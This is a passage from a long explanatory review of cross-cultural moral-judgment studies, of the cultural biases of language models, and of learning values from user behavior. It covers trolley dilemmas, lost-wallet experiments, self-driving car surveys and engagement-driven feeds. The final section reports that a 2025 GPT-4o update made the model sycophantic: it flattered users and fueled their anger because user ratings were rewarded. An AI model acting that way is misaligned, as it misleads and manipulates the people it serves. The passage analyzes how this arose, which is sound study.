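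*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 70,000 people's answers to three ordinary trolley problems from a separate part of the website. Each involves sacrificing one person to save five. In Switch, the trolley is diverted, and in Footbridge, a man is pushed into its path. In Loop, diverting the trolley saves the five only because one worker's body stops it. On average across countries, 81 percent accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

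The levels varied a good deal between countries, especially for Footbridge. Variation due only to chance should shrink among countries with larger samples. In those countries, the gap between Switch and Loop was consistently small, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge still varied.

Countries can therefore rank the dilemmas in the same order and still disagree about which actions are acceptable. Average support for pushing was 51 percent, so a modest difference in the level of support is enough to turn a majority in favor into a majority against. Common comparisons of Americans with people in China or Japan may also exaggerate the divide between East and West, because Americans were among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice one person, while people in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East.

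Awad and colleagues suggest that part of the variation comes from *relational mobility*, how easily people in a society can find new friends and partners. People tend to distrust someone who would sacrifice one person for five, and losing friends is worse where they are hard to replace. In the countries with data, relational mobility correlated with accepting the sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch and 0.64 in Footbridge. If this explanation is right, a developer has to ask whether people in low-mobility societies privately approve of the sacrifice but avoid saying so, or whether social pressure has changed what they think. The researchers consider both possible. Visitors answered on a website without an interviewer present, so they had little to gain by hiding their views, which makes it more plausible that their views really differ.

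In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated American experiments in 45 countries to test whether the same features of a case matter everywhere. Participants in the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters all objected more to sacrificing one person to save others when it required physical force. In the original experiments, force mattered more when the victim's death was the means of saving the others. Bago and colleagues found the same pattern in Western countries, but their evidence from the East and South was inconclusive and depended on which participants they excluded.

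They also found no strong link between a country's individualism and its judgments. But on the Moral Machine, people from individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger group. A developer who adjusted a system's ethics to a country's individualism score would be relying on a pattern that appears in only one of these two sets of dilemmas.

Both projects mostly reached people with access to the internet or a university. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley of Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to favor the greater good over moral rules.

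### Games, dice and lost wallets

Studies of conduct also find both similarities and differences between cultures. In *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported the results of economic games in 15 small-scale societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If both players were purely selfish, the second would accept any offer above zero, so the first would offer almost nothing. Awad and colleagues summarize this research as showing that most people in such games don't act purely out of self-interest, but that cultures differ on what counts as fair.

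Cooperation varies too. Presenting their work in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) showed results from an earlier game in which players could pay into a common pot and punish those who paid too little. Out of a possible 20, players contributed an average of 18 in Boston, 12.9 in Minsk and 9.9 in Muscat.

Their own experiment measured cheating. They gave 2,568 students in 23 countries a die in an opaque cup and asked them to roll it twice but report only the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many units of money, and a 6 paid nothing. Nobody else could see the die, so the researchers couldn't catch individual liars, but they knew what a group's reports should look like:

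| How students report | Average claim |
|---|---|
| Everyone reports the first roll | 2.5 |
| Everyone reports the better of the two rolls | 3.47 |
| Everyone claims the maximum | 5 |

The 3.47 is the average payoff if people bend the rules by reporting the better of two rolls but don't invent a number. Across the 36 possible pairs of rolls, the better roll pays 0 in one pair, 1 in three, 2 in five, 3 in seven, 4 in nine and 5 in eleven. The average is (3 + 10 + 21 + 36 + 55) / 36, or 3.47.

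Country averages ran from 2.96 to 3.96, so students in every country cheated to some extent, but well short of the maximum. The average was 3.17 in countries with less corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, and 3.53 in countries with more, which is close to what people would claim if they all reported the better roll.

Gächter and Schulz also estimated the share of fully honest students by multiplying the share who reported a 6 by six, since hardly anyone would lie to earn nothing. Their estimates ranged from 4.3 to 87 percent. These extremes probably exaggerate the real range, because with about 112 students per country, each extra student who rolls and reports a 6 raises the estimate by more than 5 points. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* reports that Mann and colleagues, by contrast, found dishonesty to be limited and similar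 across countries.

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger study, conducted outside the laboratory. Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other institutions in 40 countries. The assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet on the street and was in a hurry, then left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held money worth $13.45, adjusted for local prices. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

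Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries and wasn't significantly lower in any. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the combined rate rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with the small sum and 72 percent with the large one.

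Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict the American results and offered a bonus for accuracy. On average, they predicted that the rate would fall from 73 to 65 to 55 percent as the sum rose, but it increased. A group of 279 leading academic economists did somewhat better, predicting 69, 69 and 66 percent, but only 29 percent of them expected the rate to rise. People seem to have overestimated how selfish others are. In surveys, respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, and Cohn and colleagues think this feeling outweighed the temptation to keep it. A developer who asked the public how people behave would therefore have been told that larger sums make people less honest, when the opposite was true almost everywhere.

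Average reporting rates for lost wallets ranged from 14 to 76 percent across countries. According to a University of Zurich news release on idw, a German science news service, the rates in China, Peru, Kazakhstan and Kenya were between 8 and 20 percent. Some of this variation may have little to do with honesty. Employees had to write an email, which is a bigger step where people usually phone or use messaging apps, and someone who kept a wallet at the front desk for its owner would have counted as not reporting it. The effect of adding money is more reliable, because it was measured by comparing employees in the same country who faced the same obstacles.

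### Does conduct vary less than opinion?

These studies can't show whether people around the world act more alike than they talk, because they measure different things on different scales. A range of 62 percentage points in the rate of returned wallets isn't comparable with the spread of opinion about trolleys. To compare the two, researchers would have to ask people in each country whether they would report a wallet and then hand wallets to similar people.

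The experiment with Ugandan orphans' meals described earlier gave British and Chinese participants the same choice in real and imaginary versions. The two groups differed by 18 percentage points when the choice was imaginary and by 31 when it was real, so their conduct varied more than their opinions. The experiment covered only two countries and used different people for each version, so it is one counterexample and does not establish a general rule.

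Measures of conduct can also contain information that surveys lack. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2022) found that the rates at which people reported lost wallets helped predict countries' economic development and government effectiveness, beyond what existing measures of social trust and cooperation predicted.

### What institutions explain

A country's institutions are related to both its opinions and its conduct. On the Moral Machine, visitors from richer countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare high-status people, with a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries. Cohn and colleagues found that people were more likely to try to return lost wallets in countries with inclusive political institutions, better education and moral norms that extend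 to strangers.

Gächter and Schulz tried to establish whether bad institutions or individual cheating came first. They used 2003 measures of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, which predate their experiment by at least eight years, so their young participants can't have caused these problems. They suggest that people who see widespread cheating come to regard a little dishonesty as justifiable. But the timing doesn't rule out that some older feature of a culture produced both the bad institutions and the cheating.

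If institutions do shape moral opinions, that affects how a developer should use those opinions. People who are lenient toward jaywalkers may live in cities with few safe crossings. A car that treated jaywalking as a serious fault there would punish pedestrians for poor roads, which is a reason to respect the local answer. But Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may influence people's moral preferences, so a developer who copied the preference for high-status people in unequal countries would build that inequality into the car.

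### Whose values do language models express?

Developers who want to respect cultural differences also need to know which countries' answers their systems already resemble. Researchers usually give a language model questions from an international survey and compare its answers with each country's. In one such study, five of OpenAI's GPT models gave answers similar to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's in 71 to 81 percent of cases, but did not fully remove the Western lean.

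The results of these tests depend on how the questions are formatted. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the text of the answer. Neither change affects the meaning, yet the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between human populations in the same survey (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

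They also tried to make the models answer like people from 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. An automatically optimized prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. On average, a developer who wanted to know what Nigerians think would still have gotten closer answers from people in another country than from a model imitating Nigerians. This is compatible with the finding that naming a country usually helps, since a model's answers can improve and still be far off.

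Khan and colleagues tested a claim that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The model produced a ranking when they forced it to choose between lives in different countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison, for all 11 countries. Bigman and Gray had found much the same with people, most of whom chose equal treatment when it was offered.

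More recent work has put a number on the fragility. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models 10 questions in 30 versions that differed only in tone and in how they described the respondent. They also repeated one version with different random seeds. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

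The ratio of noise to differences between models is above 1 when the noise is larger than the differences researchers want to interpret. For example, if a model's answers varied by 0.2 between repeats and 0.5 between wordings, while the models' average answers varied by 0.5, the ratio would be (0.2 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.4. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases, or 42 percent. Changing the tone alone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on a map of world cultures, about the distance between some countries.

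Even so, every model that gave enough answers fell on the self-expression side of the map, where Western countries cluster. Both results can hold because the ratio divides by the variation between models, not between countries. If all the models lean the same way, that variation is small, and the ratio can be high even when the shared lean is real. Researchers can therefore trust the general Western lean more than any claim that one model resembles Sweden and another the Netherlands. Most of the 12 models were small or are no longer current, so their exact positions are also out of date.

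Other groups matter besides countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared 10 commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated or less religious, and more with Swedes than with Bulgarians. For each model, a person's country predicted agreement about as well as 15 social characteristics combined. But on 21 questions about basic personal values, country mattered much less for most models. Even the best predictions, using both country and social characteristics, left more than half of the variation between people unexplained.

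### Adding countries together

Suppose 70 percent of people in one country support a rule and 40 percent in another, which has three times as many people. Whether the rule has majority support depends on who counts for how much:

| Who counts equally | Calculation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Each country | (70 + 40) / 2 | 55% |
| Each person | (70 × 1 + 40 × 3) / 4 | 47.5% |
| Each website visitor, with 10 from the small country for every 1 from the large | (70 × 10 + 40 × 1) / 11 | 67.3% |

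People's opinions are the same in every row. Counting people equally follows the principle of one person, one vote, but it lets the larger country outvote the smaller one whenever they disagree. Counting countries equally prevents this by giving each resident of the small country three times the influence of a resident of the large one, but it also makes the result depend on borders. If the large country split into three equal parts, each with 40 percent support, the average by country would fall from 55 to 47.5 percent.

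Researchers choose how much each country counts even when they aren't trying to set policy. Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight their European countries by population, so that the largest ones wouldn't drive the results. That makes sense for describing differences between countries, but using it to decide what an AI system should do would need a separate justification. The Moral Machine's worldwide figures pool everyone who played, so countries with more players count for more, which would be hard to defend as a voting system.

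Both averages also hide a disagreement that a single rule can't resolve. Suppose 70 of 100 people in the first country want the rule, and 120 of 300 in the second. If both countries adopt it, 210 people (30 + 180) don't get what they want. If neither adopts it, 190 people (70 + 120) don't. If each country follows its own majority, the total falls to 150 (30 + 120).

### One default, local defaults or shared limits

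That arithmetic is the simplest argument against one global default. With a single default, a traveler would know what to expect from any car or chatbot, and a company would have only one system to test. But when majorities in different countries prefer opposite things, a single default overrules at least one of them. It is also unlikely to be neutral. The evidence on language models suggests that if developers did nothing, the default would be close to the values of educated people in rich Western countries.

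Defaults set by country would please more people, but people within a country also disagree with each other. In the example, these defaults still leave 150 of 400 people with a rule they oppose. They could also build local injustices, such as a preference for high-status people, into machines.

Training a system to match a country's opinions may also leave minority views out of its answers, because always giving the majority's answer produces the most matches. If 60 percent of a country would answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes matches a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time. A model that answers yes 60 percent of the time and no 40 percent of the time reflects the country better but matches only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

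Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found a similar effect in *Aligned but Flattened*, where they trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The models' match with real respondents improved by up to 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. But when the researchers asked the models to play people from different countries, the answers were more alike than before training. The difference between them fell from at least 17.5 points to below 11, compared with 37.9 among real people. Each model covered all 14 countries and learned from only 20 respondents in each, so a developer with more data and a separate model for each country might avoid some of this, though the incentive to favor the majority would remain.

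The third option is to set shared limits and let each country choose within them. For instance, self-driving cars everywhere might have to put people before animals and ignore social status, while each country decides how much weight to give to a pedestrian crossing illegally. This fits the evidence fairly well, because people in different countries often share a preference but differ in how strongly they hold it.

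It is hard to decide what belongs in the limits. Applying Germany's ban on considering age everywhere would overrule a preference that is especially strong in the Southern cluster. But if each country could decide how to treat age, some could allow what the German commission regards as a violation of human equality. The commission also holds that those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in it. Awad and colleagues doubt that this rule would transfer easily to countries that are more tolerant of jaywalking. People in Berlin and Lagos could accept the same rule and still disagree about whether a man who steps into traffic far from any crossing has helped to create the risk.

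## Whether people want machines to act as people do

A developer who trains a car on how people drive assumes that people want the car to drive as they do. But people may excuse things in a human driver that they wouldn't accept in a machine. They may also want their own machines to follow a different rule from other people's machines.

### The car for others and the car for oneself

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

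Respondents were much less willing to buy such a car themselves. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some cases a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy two kinds of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative to save more pedestrians. Yet even people who imagined a relative in the car rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several kinds of programming. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

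Bonnefon and colleagues call this a *social dilemma*, in which everyone is tempted to free-ride on other people's good behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protective car lowers its owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million but adds 3 in a million to the combined risk of everyone else. Each person is safer owning one, whatever others buy. But if everyone buys one, other people's cars add 3 in a million to each person's risk, so everyone's risk rises by a net 2 in a million. A person can want all cars to minimize deaths and still buy a protective one without contradicting herself, much as someone can favor higher taxes without donating to the government.

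Respondents didn't want the usual remedy, a law that binds everybody. In the fifth survey, they considered the sacrifice about equally moral for a human driver and for a car's software. They were more willing to legally require it of the software, but even then average support was below the midpoint of the scale. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Free-riding alone can't explain this, because in the example a binding law makes each person safer. Perhaps respondents disliked the idea of a government deciding that a car may kill its owner, or expected to spend more time as passengers than as pedestrians.

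Both answers are stated preferences, and nobody in the surveys bought a car, so they do not show a conflict between what people say and what they do. Sales records would be better evidence of what buyers want, but they would not show what the same people want as citizens, because a buyer chooses only her own car. She might buy a protective car and then vote to ban such cars, and a developer who learned only from purchases would not know about the vote.

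### Passenger, pedestrian and observer

People's answers also shift with the place they imagine themselves in. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, had 128 people in a Danish laboratory judge 28 crashes three times each, first as an observer and then as a passenger and as a pedestrian, in random order. Half or so had to answer within five seconds and the others within a minute. This is how often they chose to sacrifice the pedestrians:

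| Perspective | Five seconds | One minute |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

The same people therefore favored whichever side they were on, and having more time narrowed the gap between the passenger and pedestrian perspectives from 23 points to 15. The gap was smaller in the online studies, most of which had American participants. When the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian, 32 percent of people who imagined being the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 23 percent of those who imagined being the pedestrian. Most people who imagined being the passenger thus sacrificed themselves, which doesn't look much like simple selfishness. Across the six online studies, answers from the two perspectives no longer differed significantly when people had time to think.

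Asking everyone to answer as an observer may not avoid the problem. Observers in the online studies answered much as passengers did, perhaps because most participants used cars often. Frank and colleagues warn that, for this reason, surveys of the American public will probably overrepresent the passenger's view.

Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, give another reason to doubt that observers know best. They showed 184 people crashes in virtual reality, each person from a single viewpoint, and asked which of two actions was more acceptable. In one crash, the car had to endanger either a group that included children or a larger group of adults. Among those who preferred to endanger the adults, observers' confidence averaged 36 out of 100, while people who had watched as pedestrians averaged 56 to 59. Observers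 are impartial because they have nothing at stake, but for the same reason they may not have thought hard about the people who do.

Perspective changed participants' judgments in only one of the virtual-reality crashes, where the car could hit two pedestrians or drive off a cliff with two people inside. Passengers were less willing than pedestrians or observers to choose the cliff. When the alternative to hitting the pedestrians was hitting a parked van, nearly everyone preferred the van. Participants also showed no significant bias toward their own group when both groups were on foot. This suggests that perspective matters most when a case is close and the danger to the person answering is obvious, which is also when a developer most needs guidance.

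Kallioinen and colleagues mention other researchers' proposal that people might resolve the conflict by considering both perspectives. The Danish participants took both roles in turn and still answered differently in each. But nobody then asked them to settle on one rule for both roles, which would test the proposal more fairly and be closer to what a programmer has to do.

### One standard for drivers and cars

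Some researchers have inferred how cars should drive directly from how people drive. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people in a virtual car and found that they generally spared as many avatars as possible. The paper's full title presents the results as guidelines for automated vehicles. This inference assumes that people want cars to meet the same standard as drivers.

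Kallioinen and colleagues tested that premise by telling some participants that a person was driving and others that the car drove itself. The two groups mostly agreed. The overall difference between them wasn't significant in any of the five types of crash studied, though people leaned toward wanting self-driving cars to minimize harm. In an online study with 368 people, a car could swerve into a freight train, endangering its one occupant, to avoid between one and four pedestrians. From every viewpoint, a self-driving car's swerve became significantly more acceptable when two pedestrians were at risk instead of one. Observers' approval of a human driver's swerve didn't rise significantly until four were at risk. The evidence for this pattern is a complicated statistical interaction that only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.029), so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on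 it.

On this evidence, a developer who copied the choices people make in simulated crashes would build a car that behaves roughly as the public thinks it should. But Kallioinen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Luzuriaga and colleagues in which people programming a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants to protect pedestrians than people driving in a simulator were. If that result holds up, copying the drivers would produce a car that protects its occupants more than people choose when they program it themselves.

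People may also judge self-driving cars by ideas about human drivers that no longer apply. In one of Frank and colleagues' online studies, 302 people judged a crash in which a self-driving car had to sacrifice either a pedestrian or its only passenger, who sat in the front left seat or in the back. The picture showed no steering wheel. The odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian were 2.2 times as high when the passenger sat in the back. They seem to have held the passenger in the "driver's" seat partly responsible, although she had no more control over the car than someone in the back. If a developer used these answers, the car would protect passengers less when they sat in the front.

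Other experiments have compared humans with robots and AI systems. Kneer (2025), in *Seminar*, an abstract for a talk in Berlin, uses the term *value fork* for cases where people want an artificial agent to follow different moral values than a human in an otherwise identical situation. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, summarize several attempts to find such forks:

- Malle and colleagues reported in 2015 that people expected robots to make more utilitarian choices than humans. In thirteen studies published in 2025, however, they found that people held both to similar norms in trolley-like dilemmas, but blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing.
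- Chu and Liu (2023) found a fork in dilemmas where saving the others requires using the victim as a means. Fewer people thought a human should make the sacrifice than thought a robot should.
- Kneer and Viehoff (2025) asked about sharing out scarce resources. People more often wanted an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit.

When resources were scarce, people were more inclined to want the machine to be fair, even if that reduced the total benefit. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the older work that people simply want machines to count lives. In the kidney example, a hospital that trained its software on doctors' past decisions might get a program that gives more weight to extra years of life than patients want a program to give.

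The finding about blame is compatible with people holding humans and robots to the same standard. A repairman who freezes in front of a switch may have done the wrong thing and still deserve sympathy, because he was frightened and had only seconds to act. People can forgive him without wanting a robot to freeze. Records of what people did include many such failures, and software that learns from the records can't distinguish them from conduct that people admire.

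### The runaway mine train

Chen and Xie thought that earlier research had overlooked the people who design robots. A robot acts as it does because people designed it, so they asked what people think of the designers. In August 2025 they gave 1,002 American adults a story that Malle and colleagues had used. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will hit a wall. Switching the train onto a side rail will save them but kill a miner working there.

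Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman stood at the switch, and in the second, an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" did. The third and fourth added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. Participants judged the robot's action in the third and the engineers' decision to program it that way in the fourth. They said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the repairman or robot should do it or, in the fourth version, whether the engineers should program the robot to do it.

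| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Approval of the repairman and the plain robot was the same on the first question and similar on the second. It was lower in both versions that mentioned the engineers. The four versions differed significantly overall on both questions (p = 0.034 and p = 0.006), but many of the comparisons between pairs are shakier:

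| Comparison | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot minus repairman | −0.1 points (p = 0.988) | +5.6 (p = 0.143) |
| Programmed robot minus repairman | −9.3 (p = 0.027) | −4.8 (p = 0.233) |
| Programmed robot minus robot | −9.2 (p = 0.029) | −10.4 (p = 0.008) |
| Engineers minus repairman | −8.2 (p = 0.050) | −7.8 (p = 0.058) |
| Engineers minus robot | −8.1 (p = 0.053) | −13.4 (p = 0.001) |

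At the usual threshold of 0.05, mentioning the engineers made people significantly less likely to call the robot's action permissible or to say that it should act. People were also significantly less likely to say that engineers should program the sacrifice than that a plain robot should carry it out. The comparison between the engineers and the repairman matters most to a developer who wants to program a machine to do what a person should do, but it narrowly misses significance on both questions. Making ten comparisons also raises the odds that at least one will pass the threshold by chance. A strict correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.005, and only the 13.4-point gap meets it.

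Chen and Xie also did not establish that people hold repairmen and robots to the same standard. With about 250 people per version, the margin of error on a difference between versions is roughly 8 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Citing Kneer and Viehoff, they also point out that such differences are unlikely to show up in a dilemma where most people already favor saving the larger number.

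It is odd that mentioning the engineers made a difference, since participants who read about the plain robot presumably knew that someone had programmed it too. Chen and Xie suggest two possible reasons. People may accept a sacrifice as a tragic exception but object to engineers making it a standing rule, or they may object to leaving such a decision to a machine at all.

Participants' written explanations give some support to the worry about machines. Chen and Xie had a language model sort the explanations by theme. The view that robots shouldn't make life-or-death decisions appeared in 7.6 percent of answers about the plain robot and 12.4 percent of answers about the programmed one. It appeared in only 5.6 percent of answers about the engineers, even though approval on the "should" question was lowest there, so something else must have bothered those participants. None of the eight themes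 was about creating a standing rule, which leaves discomfort with such a rule as a plausible but untested explanation.

The wording of the question mattered too. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 thought that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway. They may have meant that the situation requires killing the miner even though it is wrong. A developer would count these people as opponents of the sacrifice after asking only what is permissible, but as supporters after asking only what should happen.

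### Norms for people, machines and designers

Chen and Xie distinguish three sets of norms that a developer could use as a target: how a person should act in a situation, how an AI system should act in it, and how a designer should program the system to act. In the mine dilemma, all three lead to the same rule because a majority approved of diverting the train in every version. They would lead to different rules in a closer case. If 54 percent of people thought a repairman should do something and approval for the engineers were 8 points lower, a majority would want the repairman to do it, but only 46 percent would want the engineers to program a system to do it.

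People's behavior is mainly evidence of the norms for people, and only to the extent that they do what they think is right. Watching a thousand repairmen decide whether to throw a switch wouldn't show whether anyone wants a robot to do the same. Those who want to learn from choices can reasonably reply that researchers could instead observe how people choose and use machines. Someone who buys a self-driving car, changes its settings or takes back the wheel reveals something about what she wants from it. But she makes these choices mostly for herself, so the conflict between what people want as buyers and what they want as citizens remains.

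Surveys can ask about all three kinds of norms, so a developer who relies on them must choose which to ask about. Asking about designers seems best if the aim is to avoid a public backlash. After a fatal crash, reporters will find out that engineers wrote the rule, and Chen and Xie warn that behavior people accept in a machine may seem inappropriate to them once they learn that someone programmed it deliberately. There is also a case for asking about machines, because a pedestrian's chance of surviving depends on what the car does, however people feel about the engineers. It is also unclear how far the result applies to systems that learn from data, since the story didn't say whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on examples. People might judge engineers less strictly for behavior they didn't explicitly program.

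Supporters of considered judgment could argue that the disagreement arises because participants hadn't finished thinking the question through. Each participant saw only one version, so none could notice that they might judge the robot and its engineers differently. Researchers could show people all four versions and ask whether they stand by the difference. Some would probably decide that mentioning the programmers doesn't matter, and would have to revise one of their answers. Others might give a reason for the difference that a developer could use.

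A developer who relies on argued principles needs such a reason from the start because, as Kneer notes, whether people hold humans and machines to different standards is a separate question from whether they should. One relevant difference is whom the agent acts for. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) describes a "moral proxy problem", which arises when a machine decides on someone's behalf but it is unclear whose. A car may have some license to favor its owner if it acts for her, as a human driver might favor her own child, but not if it acts for everyone on the road.

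Another difference is that designers decide in advance. This could make the sacrifice easier to justify, because a repairman who leaves the switch alone can say that he killed nobody, while engineers who program a robot to leave it alone have still chosen who will die. They also don't know who the victim will be, so they can't be singling anyone out. On the other hand, a miner assigned to the side rail would work every shift knowing that his employer had already decided to sacrifice him if a train lost its brakes. Researchers could test whether this is what troubles people by asking them about a company handbook that orders human repairmen to divert the train. If people object to the handbook as much as to the program, their complaint is about the standing rule and has little to do with machines.

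## What AI systems learned from users' behavior

Companies already train software on how people use it. Social media sites fill their feeds with posts like those that held people's attention, and chatbot developers train on replies that users rated highly. Such systems may learn what people value or only what tempts them. Researchers can partly tell which by comparing what users did with what they said they wanted, and sometimes with what happened to them afterward.

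### Chips, salad and one more video

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest has eaten nearly all the chips, the host may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will take it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, he could safely refill it. A company that judges its feed by how much people consume can make the same mistake, because it can't easily tell which posts people keep consuming but would rather not be shown.

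Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item hooks the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. Each item is worth v to the reflective self while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once the reflective self has lost interest, she gets nothing more from the feed, but she keeps scrolling until an item fails to hook her. This gives:

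expected items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the time while she is interested and the second covers the time after that. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that she stays interested for an average of 10 items and gains 1 from each:

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items viewed | Net value to her |
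|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Above about 0.91 | 0 | 0, because she quits |

A company that tracked only the number of items viewed would believe it was improving the feed through the third row, and would then lose one of its heaviest users without warning. It also could not tell this change from a real improvement. If it kept p at 0 and raised q to about 0.93, so that the feed stayed interesting for longer, she would also view 14 items, but they would be worth 14 to her instead of 6.

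Items that hook people aren't always bad for them. If more tempting items were also more enjoyable, so that v equaled 2 + p, her net value would be 10 when p was 0, 14 when p was 0.5, and 10 again when p was 0.9.

The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it harms them because it assumes that people want whatever they consume. Kleinberg and colleagues make their own assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Behavior alone can't justify that assumption, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

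### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for a conflict between users' behavior and their stated preferences in a real feed. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting user behavior, such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

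Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection was angrier and more hostile to users' political opponents, and it left users feeling worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that users spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. Time on the site was therefore a reasonable guide to users' preferences for the feed as a whole, but a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

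The researchers also built a third feed from the participants' answers. They scored each person's 20 or so tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the participant's opponents and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

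Participants could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents for them to approve. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties by whether a tweet attacked the other side, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But the rule came from the researchers' judgment that such hostility is bad, not from anything the users had said or done.

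### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring replies on several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

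An example with invented scores shows how that can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

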